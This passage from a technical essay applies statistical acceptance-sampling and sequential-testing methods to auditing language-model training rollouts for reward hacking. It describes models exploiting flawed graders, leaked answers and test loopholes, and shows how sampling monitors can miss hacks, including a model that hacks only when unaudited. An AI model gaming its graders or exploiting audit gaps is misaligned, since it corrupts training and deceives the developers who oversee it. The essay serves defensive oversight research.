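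The outgoing rate also doesn't measure how much the model learns from the hacks that get through. In GRPO, that depends on the other rewards in each hack's group. Correcting the hacks that audits find can push the model away from hacking. In a small language model experiment, Moya and colleagues audited only a quarter of the accepted responses and used the verdicts to correct training, and the model still ended with 95.2% of its answers correct.

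### Dodge's continuous plan

Lots suit goods that arrive in boxes. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for items coming off a production line one after another, and it needs no lots at all. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives its rules and formulas. Applied to rollouts, the plan has two steps:

1. Audit every rollout until i in a row are clean.
2. Then audit a random fraction f of the rollouts. As soon as one of them is a hack, return to step 1.

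The developer corrects or removes every hack found in either step. The developer uses only the most recent audit results to decide how closely to look, and doesn't need an estimate of the hack rate.

The outgoing rate follows from one full cycle through the two steps. Write q for 1 − p, the chance that a rollout is clean. During step 1, the average number of rollouts needed for i clean ones in a row is

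u = (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i)

During step 2, each rollout has a chance f × p of being both a hack and audited, so the step lasts for an average of

v = 1 / (f × p)

rollouts. No hack escapes during step 1. During step 2, each hack has a chance f of being the one that the audit catches, so (1 − f)/f hacks escape on average before that happens. With f = 5%, that is 19 hacks, whatever the hack rate. Dividing the escaped hacks by the length of the cycle gives

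outgoing rate = [(1 − f)/f] / (u + v)

and multiplying top and bottom by f × p × q^i turns this into

outgoing rate = p(1 − f)q^i / [f + (1 − f)q^i]

The table uses f = 5% and i = 100.

| Hack rate before audits | Share of rollouts audited | Hack rate reaching the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 5.4% | 0.085% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 99.95% | 0.005% |

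The outgoing rate peaks at about 1.5%, when the model hacks on about 2.5% of rollouts. At higher hack rates, the developer almost always audits every rollout, because 100 clean rollouts in a row are so rare. At a 10% hack rate, such a streak would take about 376,000 rollouts on average, more than seven times the length of the LeetCode run.

At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09%, step 1 would usually end within the first batch, and the developer would then audit about 13 of the 256 rollouts in each batch. If the hack rate later rose to 25%, the audits would catch a hack after 80 more rollouts on average. Dodge also had a rule for choosing f to catch sudden deterioration quickly. If the hack rate jumps to r, the chance that no audit finds a hack among the next M rollouts is (1 − f × r)^M, and the developer picks f to make that chance small enough. For a 95% chance of noticing a jump to 5% within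 one batch of 256, f must be just over 23%.

Rollouts in a batch finish at about the same time, so they have no natural order. The developer can shuffle them and apply the rules before the update. Correcting a hack's reward changes its group's mean and standard deviation, so the software also has to recompute the advantages of the other 15 rollouts in the group.

The jump from 5% to 100% is hard on auditors. At five minutes per audit, 13 audits take about an hour and a full batch takes more than 21 hours, while the LeetCode run completes a step in under a minute. Hryniewicz considers this abrupt switching the plan's weakest point. A later version by Dodge and Mary Torrey returns to full checking only if another defect turns up among the next k sampled items. This leads to fewer unnecessary switches, but with k = 100 and the same f and i, the limit on the outgoing rate rises from 1.5% to 1.9%.

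### When the hack rate does not hold still

The 1.5% limit depends on what quality engineers call statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines a process as in control if every item has the same probability of being defective and the items are independent of one another. Training violates both conditions, because each update changes the model's probability of hacking, and 16 rollouts of the same prompt are likely to find the same loophole.

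Dependence between rollouts is enough to raise the limit substantially. If hacks come only in whole groups of 16 and the developer goes through the rollouts group by group, a similar calculation with groups in place of single rollouts gives a limit of about 4.6% instead of 1.5%. Long stretches without hacks are more common when hacks cluster, so full checking ends too soon. Shuffling the rollouts in each batch before auditing removes much of this problem, and a single random sample from a fixed lot doesn't have it.

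A changing hack rate can do more harm. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, though a different one from Dodge's. Hryniewicz gives it as

(1 − f) / (1 + i × f)

For f = 5% and i = 100, this is 15.8%, more than ten times the earlier figure. The worst case occurs when the model hacks on every rollout while the developer is sampling and on none while the developer is checking everything. Sampling then lasts for 20 rollouts on average, and 19 of those hacks escape. Full checking ends after 100 clean rollouts, so 19 out of every 120 rollouts, or 15.8%, are undetected hacks.

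Hryniewicz notes that critics find this case unrealistic because it requires an all-knowing "evil demon" to run the production line. He prefers a model in which the process runs at an acceptable rate and then suddenly jumps to an unacceptable one, which is closer to what happened in the LeetCode runs. But unlike a factory machine, a model in training can learn from inspection, so training could produce a weaker version of the demon's pattern without the model intending it. Full checking removes the reward for hacking, so hacking becomes rarer. Sampling then resumes, and most hacks are rewarded again.

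Other plans keep their limit even against the demon. Girshick describes a family of them that Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz introduced in 1945. In the simplest, the developer divides a lot into segments of k rollouts and audits one random rollout from each segment in turn. After finding m hacks, the developer audits all the remaining segments completely. With 640 segments of 20 rollouts and m = 10, the average outgoing rate cannot exceed

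(19/20) × (10/640) = 1.48%

For every hack that a random audit finds in a segment of 20, the audits miss an average of 19 others. The developer stops sampling at the tenth find, so the audits miss at most 190 hacks on average among the 12,800 rollouts. This bound holds even if the hack rate varies and the rollouts are not independent. It holds only if the developer chooses at random within each segment after the model has produced the rollouts, so that the model cannot place its hacks in rollouts it knows won't be audited.

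Girshick points out that the demon can still make the output very uneven. If the first 200 rollouts are all hacks, the developer finds ten and misses the other 190. In the LeetCode run, those 190 would all fall within a single batch of 256, and the model would learn from that batch before the long-run average could recover.

### Deming's case for checking everything or nothing

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician influential in Japanese manufacturing, opposed such sampling plans. Baudin (2017) recounts that Deming's 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* dismissed acceptance sampling as a waste of money that guaranteed defective products for some customers. Deming proposed comparing the defect rate with a ratio of costs instead.

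Let a be the cost of auditing one rollout and h the harm done by one hack that reaches the update. If the developer audits a fraction f of the rollouts, the average cost per rollout is

f × a + (1 − f) × p × h

This is a straight line in f, so its lowest point is at one end. The best choice is to audit nothing if p is below a/h and everything if p is above a/h. Sampling also can't help sort the lots when every rollout has the same independent chance of being a hack, because the number of hacks in the sample then gives no information about the number in the rest of the lot.

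If each audit costs $5 and 0.09% of rollouts are hacks, auditing every rollout is worthwhile only if an undetected hack does more than about $5,600 of harm. If 25% are hacks, the threshold is $20. Running the real tests for a programming problem costs so little that a developer should nearly always do it on every rollout.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) stresses that the all-or-none rule holds only under certain conditions, the most important here being a stable and known defect rate. Dodge and Romig had already conceded in 1929 that factories could often skip inspection if quality stayed constant. They sampled because people and machines fail from time to time, and quality then worsens without warning. A model in training is much less stable than a telephone factory. Qwen3-4B took up hacking so quickly that, under Deming's rule, the developer could be right to check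 nothing at the start of the run and everything by the end. The developer needs some audits in between to learn when to switch.

Dodge's continuous plan comes fairly close to doing this. Suppose an audit costs $5 and an escaped hack does $100 of harm, which puts Deming's threshold at 5%. With f = 5% and i = 100, the developer audits about 5% of rollouts at the starting hack rate, 90% at the threshold and nearly all of them at 10%. The developer has to audit a small fraction even in the good period because it doesn't know the hack rate.

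The harm h is harder to justify as a fixed number, because a rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely, whereas one defective telephone part doesn't make the next more likely to be defective. A hack that escapes detection early in the run, when hacking is still rare, may therefore do far more harm than one among thousands later on. Deming's formula would then call for full checking at a much lower hack rate than today's visible harm suggests. Baudin advises factories to accept goods from trusted suppliers without inspection and to check everything from new or doubtful ones until quality improves. For training, that would mean auditing every rollout from a new environment at first, and keeping some random audits even after the environment has proved reliable, because the model using it will keep changing.

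## Testing repeatedly while training continues

Testing repeatedly during a run makes a false alarm more likely, because each test can raise one. Under the earlier plan of 500 audits with at most two hacks allowed, a lot with an acceptable hack rate of 0.1% fails 1.4% of the time. If the developer applies the plan to a new lot at each of 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.986^20, or about 25%. With 50 checkpoints, it is about half.

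A false alarm here is one raised while the hack rate is still tolerable, even though the hacks that triggered it are real. Sequential tests are for developers who expect occasional hacks and want to know when the rate becomes too high.

### What repeated looks do to error rates

The risk of a false alarm grows more slowly if each check adds new audits to the old ones, because successive results then resemble each other, but it still grows a lot. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a single check. The rate rises to 14.2% after five equally spaced checks, 37.4% after 100, and 53% after 1,000.

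Software teams make this mistake with language models too. Li (*Who Drifted*, 2026) studied teams that use one model to judge another's output and want to know whether the judge's scoring has changed. Li describes the usual practice as rerunning a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window whenever a new score arrives. When nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of cases.

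Testing repeatedly also makes it too easy to clear an environment. The previous section listed five plans, ranging from one that allows no hacks in 299 audits to one that allows four in 913. Each has a 5% chance of passing an environment with a 1% hack rate. If a developer starts with 299 audits and extends the sample to the next size on the list whenever it fails, an environment with a hack rate of exactly 1% has about a 12% chance of eventually passing.

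The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each test before raising an alarm. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, describes a 1974 calculation by Klim McPherson in which testing ten times raised a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% for each test brought the overall rate back to 5%. For the 20 checkpoints, allowing three hacks per lot instead of two lowers the overall false-alarm risk from 25% to about 3.5%, but a lot with a 1% hack rate then passes 26% of the time instead of 12%.

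These corrections require a schedule of checks. A more flexible version, alpha spending, lets researchers change the number and timing of checks during a study, but *Sequential Analysis* warns that the results so far must not influence the decision to check. A developer who runs an extra check because the audit results have started to look suspicious breaks that condition.

### Wald's test, step by step

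The sequential probability ratio test compares two hack rates after every audit. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War for data that arrive one item at a time, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

Suppose the developer accepts a rate of 0.1% and wants to catch a rate of 1%. The developer allows a 1% risk of a false alarm (α) and a 5% risk of a miss (β), which means clearing the run when the rate is 1%. The test then works as follows:

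1. Start the score at zero.
2. For each audited hack, add ln(0.01 / 0.001) = 2.30, because a hack is ten times as likely at the higher rate.
3. For each clean rollout, add ln(0.99 / 0.999) = −0.009, because a clean rollout is very slightly less likely at the higher rate.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(95) = 4.55.
5. Clear the run if the score falls to ln(β / (1 − α)) = −2.99.
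6. Otherwise, audit another rollout.

A hack outweighs about 254 clean rollouts, so the developer only has to count both kinds and consult a table.

| Hacks found | Raise the alarm if clean rollouts number at most | Clear the run when clean rollouts reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 330 |
| 1 | never | 585 |
| 2 | 5 | 839 |
| 3 | 260 | 1,094 |
| 4 | 514 | 1,348 |

The test takes about 440 audits on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 360 if it is 1%. A fixed-size sample with the same permitted risks needs about 770, roughly twice as many. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer audits on average at either rate. The actual false-alarm risk is closer to 0.4% than to 1%, because each hack adds so much to the score that it usually jumps well past the threshold.

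The test saves fewer audits when the true hack rate lies between the two rates. At about 0.4%, the evidence from hacks and the evidence from clean rollouts nearly cancel out, so the test takes about as many audits on average as the fixed sample, and sometimes far more.

A bigger problem for training is that Wald's test assumes a constant hack rate. If the developer audits 1% of a LeetCode run, or 2.56 rollouts per step, it takes 129 steps to collect 330 clean rollouts. Hacking took over in those runs within 80 to 100 steps. Suppose instead that hacking starts at step 100, after 256 clean audits. Those audits of earlier versions of the model will have lowered the score to −2.3, offsetting part of the evidence that the current model hacks, so the developer will usually need four hacks to reach the alarm.

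### Betting on the hack rate

Wald's test has prescribed stopping points, but developers also stop for unplanned reasons, such as a deadline or a crash. More recent methods give guarantees that hold no matter when or why the developer stops.

One way to understand them is as a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the hack rate is at most 0.1%. Each hack multiplies the money by 10, and each clean rollout multiplies it by 0.991. If the rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

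0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1

so the game is fair, and at any lower rate the developer loses money on average. A result known as Ville's inequality says that the chance of such a bet ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. If the developer raises the alarm at $100, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1% over the entire run, even with a look after every audit.

Statisticians call the running total an e-process. The multipliers are the ratios from Wald's test before taking logarithms, and *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) notes that a likelihood ratio of this sort is itself an e-process. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives the general multiplier as

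1 + λ(y − m)

Here m is the hack rate under test, y is 1 for a hack and 0 for a clean rollout, and λ is the size of the bet. The developer may change λ during the run, but must choose it before seeing the next audit. With m = 0.001 and λ = 9.009, the formula gives multipliers of 10 for a hack and 0.991 for a clean rollout. The hack rate may also vary, as long as it stays at or below m while the guarantee is meant to hold. Li built a monitor for language-model products from such betting tests and found no false alarms in the 16 configurations tested.

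To estimate the rate, the developer places a separate bet against every possible value of it. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the values whose bets have not yet reached 1/α form a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that with a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate, so the developer can stop at any of them. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at a single sample size chosen beforehand. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) traces confidence sequences, which predate the betting language, to Hoeffding, Darling and Robbins, and Lai.

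Even if the audits find no hacks, the number of audits needed to rule out a hack rate of 1% with 95% confidence depends on how the developer bets.

| Bet against a 1% hack rate | Clean audits needed | Effect of one hack |
|---|---|---|
| Stake everything on each rollout being clean | 299 | Loses all the money |
| Bet as if the true rate were 0.1% | 332 | Leaves a tenth of the money |
| Spread the dollar evenly over all possible rates | 984 | Leaves about a tenth of the money if it comes near the end, more if it comes earlier |

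The all-or-nothing bet needs no more audits than a fixed sample, but a single hack ends it. With the evenly spread bet, the developer doesn't have to guess the likely rate but needs more than three times as many audits. A 1% sample of a 200-step LeetCode run contains only 512 rollouts, so the evenly spread bet could never rule out a rate of 1% there. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how to adjust bets when the number of audits has a hard limit. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) has versions for sampling without replacement, which a developer can use to audit the saved rollouts of a finished run without reading any rollout twice.

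The standard confidence sequence still estimates a single constant rate, so if the hacking rate has risen from zero to 20%, its intervals have no single value to contain.

### Detecting a change

Reward hacking usually starts near zero and climbs, so a developer who is watching a run mostly needs to know when the rate has changed. In 1954, E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a rule for this called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It can use the same points as Wald's test, but the score never drops below zero:

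new score = max(0, old score + points for the latest audit)

The developer raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. A long clean stretch no longer offsets evidence of later hacks, and the developer never declares the run clean, so monitoring continues.

Take h = 4. One hack lifts the score from zero to 2.30, and it takes another 255 clean rollouts to bring it back down. If a second hack turns up with no more than 66 clean rollouts in between, the score passes 4. (Three or more hacks spaced a little further apart can also do it.)

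Any rule that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers measure the average time until one. With a steady hack rate of 0.1%, that average is about 13,800 audits, the number you would get by auditing 1% of the rollouts in 27 LeetCode runs of 200 steps. Engineers also measure the delay between a rise in the hack rate and the alarm. The next table gives both for steps of 256 rollouts with 1% audited, assuming that the score starts at zero and the hack rate stays constant.

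| Hack rate | Average steps between hacks found | Average steps until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 391 | 5,400 (false alarm) |
| 1% | 39 | 104 |
| 5% | 7.8 | 16 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3 |

At a 5% hack rate, each step contains about 13 hacks, but the audits find only about one every eight steps. The alarm goes off after two detected hacks, which takes about 16 steps. Auditing 5% of rollouts instead would cut the delay to about three steps, but there would be a false alarm every 1,080 steps. Raising the threshold by 2.3 makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer, but the audits must then find about one more hack before a real alarm.

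CUSUM needs a good estimate of the normal hack rate. If stray hacks make up 0.3% of rollouts instead of 0.1%, the same rule raises a false alarm about every 1,700 audits, or roughly once every three runs. Li tested a related detector, Page–Hinkley, on one real change in a judge. Li had to calibrate it on separate data without changes. It then stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the change only 8% of the time.

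When an automated judge does the scoring, an alarm may occur because the judge has changed, rather than the model in training. To check for this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. The model in training can't affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. This check identified a silent version change in all 60 of Li's runs.

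### How fast hacking spreads

Whether 16 steps is quick enough depends on how fast hacking grows. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured this by planting a hack. A Llama model with about a billion parameters wrote short texts on request and received a hidden extra reward for using a certain word, such as "silver". The share of responses containing the word stayed near zero at first, then rose to about 50% in roughly 20 steps.

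In another experiment, on stories about an ancient forest, the researchers varied how common the rewarded word was before training.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, because rarer hacks only take longer to learn. A model is much more likely to produce a word by chance than a working exploit, so the step counts may not apply to other tasks.

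Suppose the hack rate in a LeetCode-sized run rises exponentially from 1% to 50% in 20 steps, about as fast as "silver". A developer who audits 1% of rollouts will typically find the second hack when the rate has already reached about 12%, around seven steps before half of all rollouts are hacks.

Growth was slower in the LeetCode runs of Li and colleagues, where hacks made up 24.2% of rollouts by step 80. If growth was steady, the rate doubled about every ten steps from a start of 0.09%, and the second find would come at around 4% or 5%, more than 20 steps before the rate reached 24%. Real outbreaks are probably less regular, with a longer quiet period and a steeper climb. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's earlier training matters. In its arithmetic environment, models that had not hacked before were fine-tuned on examples of which about 1.2%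 were hacks. They then started reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero, and several learned to hack within 100 steps.

The average number of hacks before the alarm doesn't depend on how fast hacking grows, as under Dodge's continuous plan. A developer who audits 1% of rollouts at random will find a second hack after 200 have occurred, on average. Those 200 might be spread over 50 steps or occur in a single batch. To lower the average to 20, the developer must audit 10% of rollouts.

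This assumes that audits finish instantly. Even at a 1% audit rate, a single human auditor would fall further behind with every LeetCode step, and the alarm would come long after the run had ended. Continuous monitoring therefore needs automated audits, a team of auditors, or pauses in training.

After an alarm, the developer must work out how far back to restore the model. The last audit at which the CUSUM score was zero gives a rough starting point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the beginning and end of training can reveal hacking but not when it began. It recommends looking for an early period in which the hack is weak or absent, a sharp rise, and a later period in which the hack still earns reward. The developer can find these periods by auditing more saved rollouts from near the suspected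 start.

### Forecasting hacks before they appear in samples

All these tests depend on hacks appearing in the audits. Several groups have tried to measure a model's tendency to hack before any appear.

EleutherAI uses importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of hacks with no reasoning attached. They let this copy, called the donor, write the first few words of its reasoning on a problem, and the original model continues from there. If the original then hacks, the hack counts only in proportion to how likely the original was to write that opening itself:

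weight = probability of the opening under the original / probability under the donor

If the donor is a thousand times more likely to write the opening, the hack gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimated hack rate is the average weight over all attempts, with attempts that don't end in a hack weighted zero.

The researchers tried this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, using programming problems with deliberately flawed graders. Early in training, the estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the measured rate of hacking was about 0.03%, and the estimate was 100,000 times lower. The estimate came within a factor of six of the measured rate only when that rate had reached 6.6%, and by then ordinary sampling would have found hacks easily. Later estimates were too high, and some exceeded 100%.

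The failure occurred because the donor's openings were about exploiting the grader from the start, whereas most early hacks came from innocent-looking reasoning that ended in exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the hacks contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which a type of hack later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it didn't. The researchers acknowledge that this test was much easier than the real task. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not been trained to hack. The method also needs examples of the hack in advance, so it may miss one that nobody has thought of.

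In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) show the model a fixed set of hacked solutions at each checkpoint and ask whether each one solves the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it gets past the grader. Two other language models grade the answers, and the score is the share of solutions on which the model does well on all three questions. In a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained with reinforcement learning, the score passed 0.35 around step 124. The hack rate reached a sustained 25% about 40 steps later.

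The score also added information beyond the current hack rate. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high score were hacking at 37% twenty steps later, while those already at 15–30% but with a low score reached only 25%. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold for descriptive purposes and tested only known exploits in programming tasks, so a developer can't simply use it as an alarm. Their results do give a reason to watch closely after repairing a grader. When they switched to a correct reward, hacking dropped from 40% to 3%, but the score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed grader, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

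Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast hacking before a run begins. Their simulator doesn't contain a language model. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes for a batch of prompts and adjusts the probabilities for all prompts, using effects learned from real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of dates for the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of rollouts are hacks. (They also count correct solutions that come with sabotaged tests.)

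The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted when reward hacking would begin in eight training set-ups for Qwen3-4B. Compared with ten real runs of each set-up, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a set-up to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies between runs of the same set-up. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of onset across the eight set-ups was 0.85.

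One of the eight set-ups probably makes the average error misleadingly low. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, as would happen if hacking never reached half of rollouts, because Deng and colleagues then record the final step as the onset. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator's advantage also nearly disappears for early onsets. Its error score was 0.079, against 0.083 for five real runs, when predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. A developer deciding when to start auditing more heavily would care most about this prediction.

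SimHack is more useful for choosing between training plans. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four orderings of the prompts, which in real runs delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. Sampling more rollouts per prompt also led to earlier hacking, presumably because the model had more chances to find the loophole. Deng and colleagues also found that a model with a higher initial hack rate can take longer to reach onset, so Prime Intellect's pattern for single words doesn't hold across models and training set-ups.

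The forecast doesn't reduce the amount of checking. The simulator requires earlier runs on the same prompts with every rollout labelled, and labelling them requires a reliable detector for a hack the developer already knows about. It also requires the starting probabilities for each prompt. For the LeetCode loophole, Deng and colleagues estimated these from 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems. That is about a million rollouts, 20 times as many as a 200-step training run produces.

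## Reward hacking concentrated in a few tasks

SimHack needs a separate starting probability for every prompt because models don't hack evenly across tasks. A loophole is usually in one grader or one badly written problem, so a run with an overall hack rate of 0.1% may have thousands of tasks with no hacks and a handful with many. How a developer spreads a given number of audits across tasks therefore affects how much they learn.

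### Why hacks cluster

The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) contains 154 hard programming problems, nine of them ambiguous. In these nine, the grader accepts only one of several valid outputs, or some test cases contradict the problem statement. Sometimes the expected output is so arbitrary that an honest solution has almost no chance of passing. Models hacked much more often on the ambiguous problems than on the others.

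A flaw can also affect a whole environment. Of the 147 environments in *Avalon-M1*, 60 needed repairs because they revealed reference answers, grading criteria or hidden test names through feedback, metadata or error messages, while only two needed a fix against programs that looked up stored answers. A developer therefore can't assume that only one environment is bad. Hacks can also be common within a flawed environment. In one where the task was to write a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score that a program gets by printing "error" every time.

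Rollouts in the same group share a prompt as well as a grader, so they tend to go wrong together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation between checkers' mistakes within a group of 0.53 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, across nearly 25,000 groups, and 0.66 for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures don't measure hacking directly, because a checker's mistakes can include rejecting correct answers, but 0.5 is a reasonable working value for the correlation.

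Clustering can also save work. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on flawed coding benchmarks, notes that separate audits of attempts at the same task repeatedly find the same defects. Its more efficient method shares tests between attempts, because writing a test that exposes a defect takes a lot of work but running it on another attempt takes a single execution. Similarly, a developer who finds one hack can search the task's other rollouts for it before running more audits.

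### Reading whole groups

Clustering hardly affects the earlier sample sizes if the developer draws each rollout separately, but it affects them a great deal if the developer draws groups at random and reads all 16 rollouts in each.

Count each rollout as 1 if it is a hack and 0 if it isn't, so that its variance is v = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two rollouts in the same group. It is 0 if one hack reveals nothing about the rest of the group, and 1 if either all of the rollouts are hacks or none are. The average of m rollouts from one group then has variance

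[m × v + m(m − 1) × ρ × v] / m² = (v / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The m(m − 1) term comes from the pairs of rollouts within the group. Independent rollouts would give v/m, so reading whole groups multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of 16 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, so reading 299 rollouts as whole groups provides about as much information as reading 299 / 8.5, or about 35, independent rollouts. If all 299 are clean, they rule out hack rates above roughly 8%, rather than the 1% that 299 independent rollouts would give.

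A correlation of 0.5 can be pictured as a few affected groups in which half of the rollouts are hacks. At an overall hack rate of 1%, 2% of groups are affected. A developer who reads 19 whole groups, or 304 rollouts, has a 32% chance of including an affected group. Drawing 299 rollouts separately from the whole run gives a 95% chance of finding a hack.

Looking at a group together is still useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking groups for identical or very similar patches that received different grades, which a reviewer can't notice from one rollout. Reading several answers to the same problem is also quicker per answer. If an auditor needs four minutes to understand a problem and one more minute for each rollout, one rollout takes five minutes, but five rollouts of the same problem take only nine.

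| Rollouts read per prompt | Rollouts read in an hour | Equivalent independent rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 16 | 48 | 5.6 |

Under these assumptions, auditing two rollouts per prompt is slightly better than auditing one, but auditing whole groups gives less than half as much information per hour. Whole-group audits make more sense when the goal is to change what the model learns, since GRPO compares rewards within a group.

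### A quota for every environment

Suppose 147 environments supply equal numbers of rollouts, and the model hacks on 10% of rollouts in one environment and never in the others. The overall hack rate is 0.068%, so an auditor would have to check about 4,400 rollouts, randomly sampled from the whole run, for a 95% chance of finding a hack.

The alternative is stratified sampling, in which the developer draws a separate random sample from each environment. Detecting a 10% hack rate in any one environment with 95% confidence takes 29 audits per environment, or 4,263 across 147 environments, which is only about 3% fewer than simple random sampling needs. Stratifying also reduces the variance of the estimated overall hack rate by only about 10% compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

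The main benefit is that every environment gets enough audits. A simple random sample of 4,400 gives each environment 30 audits on average, but about three environments will get fewer than 20. With 19 audits, the chance of missing a 10% hack rate is 13.5% rather than 5%.

This matters much more when environments differ in size. If the flawed environment supplies only 200 of a million rollouts, a 10% hack rate means 20 hacks. A simple random sample would need about 139,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one, while 27 audits within that environment would be enough. Sizes can also change during training. Avalon-M1's software, for example, gives more rollouts to environments whose average reward is changing quickly. A spreading hack changes the average reward, so a newly exploited environment might receive extra rollouts until its reward levels off, and few after that.

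Stratifying saves more audits when hacking is more concentrated. If the model hacks every time in one of the 147 equally sized environments, one audit from each environment, 147 in total, is certain to reveal it. A simple random sample needs 439 audits for a 95% chance of revealing it.

If the developer has a 95% chance of catching hacking in each environment, the chance of catching it in all of them is lower. If 20 environments each had a 10% hack rate, 29 audits in each would miss about one of the 20 on average. To keep the chance of missing even one environment at or below 5%, even if all 147 had that hack rate, the developer needs 76 audits in each, or 11,172 in total.

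Tasks within an environment can differ too. In one set of coding tasks that the Avalon-M1 team used, 519 of 2,698 had the finished implementation on a branch the model could reach. The 29 rollouts from an environment should therefore come from 29 different tasks where possible, not from two groups. A quota for every task would usually take too long to audit. Avalon-M1 trained on 30,509 distinct tasks, so even one five-minute audit per task would take more than 2,500 hours.

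### Auditing suspicious rollouts more often

A developer will often want to audit a larger share of the rollouts from a new environment, a recently repaired grader or a task with an unclear specification. A monitor that takes little compute can also flag suspicious rollouts for auditing. Targeting audits in these ways finds more hacks per audit, but the share of hacks among the audited rollouts is then a poor estimate of the share in the whole run.

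The correction is to count each hack in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If rollout i had a probability πᵢ of being in the sample, then

estimated number of hacks = sum of 1 / πᵢ over the hacks found

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It is right on average because a hack with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 hacks if it is selected and as none otherwise.

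Suppose a text search marks 1,000 of the 51,200 rollouts in a LeetCode run as suspicious. The developer audits 500 of them and finds 200 hacks, then audits 502 of the other 50,200 and finds one. Hacks make up 20% of the audited rollouts, but the weighted estimate is

200 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.01 = 500 hacks

or just under 1% of the run. A fifth of that estimate comes from a single rollout. With independent selection, each hack in the run adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated count, so small selection probabilities make the estimate very noisy. The table shows the effect for 100 hacks that all have the same chance of selection.

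| Chance of selection (π) | Weight of each hack found | Standard error of the estimate | Chance of finding none of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 | almost zero |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 316 | 90% |

In the last row, the developer usually estimates zero hacks but occasionally 1,000. Li and colleagues derive the same factor for a correction to training updates, where the noise affects the model as well as the estimate.

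The usual standard error can also be misleadingly small when the sample contains no hacks from the low-probability group. If the developer had found no hacks among the 502 unsuspicious rollouts sampled, the estimate would have been 400 with a standard error of about 20. By the rule of three, all the unsuspicious rollouts in the run could still have contained up to 300 more hacks. Reporting a separate bound for each part of the run is safer.

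No weighting can account for hacks among rollouts that have no chance of being selected, so some random auditing has to remain everywhere, including in environments with a long clean record and among rollouts that look innocent. A suspicion score reflects the hacks people already know about, and developers need random audits to find the hacks that the score misses.

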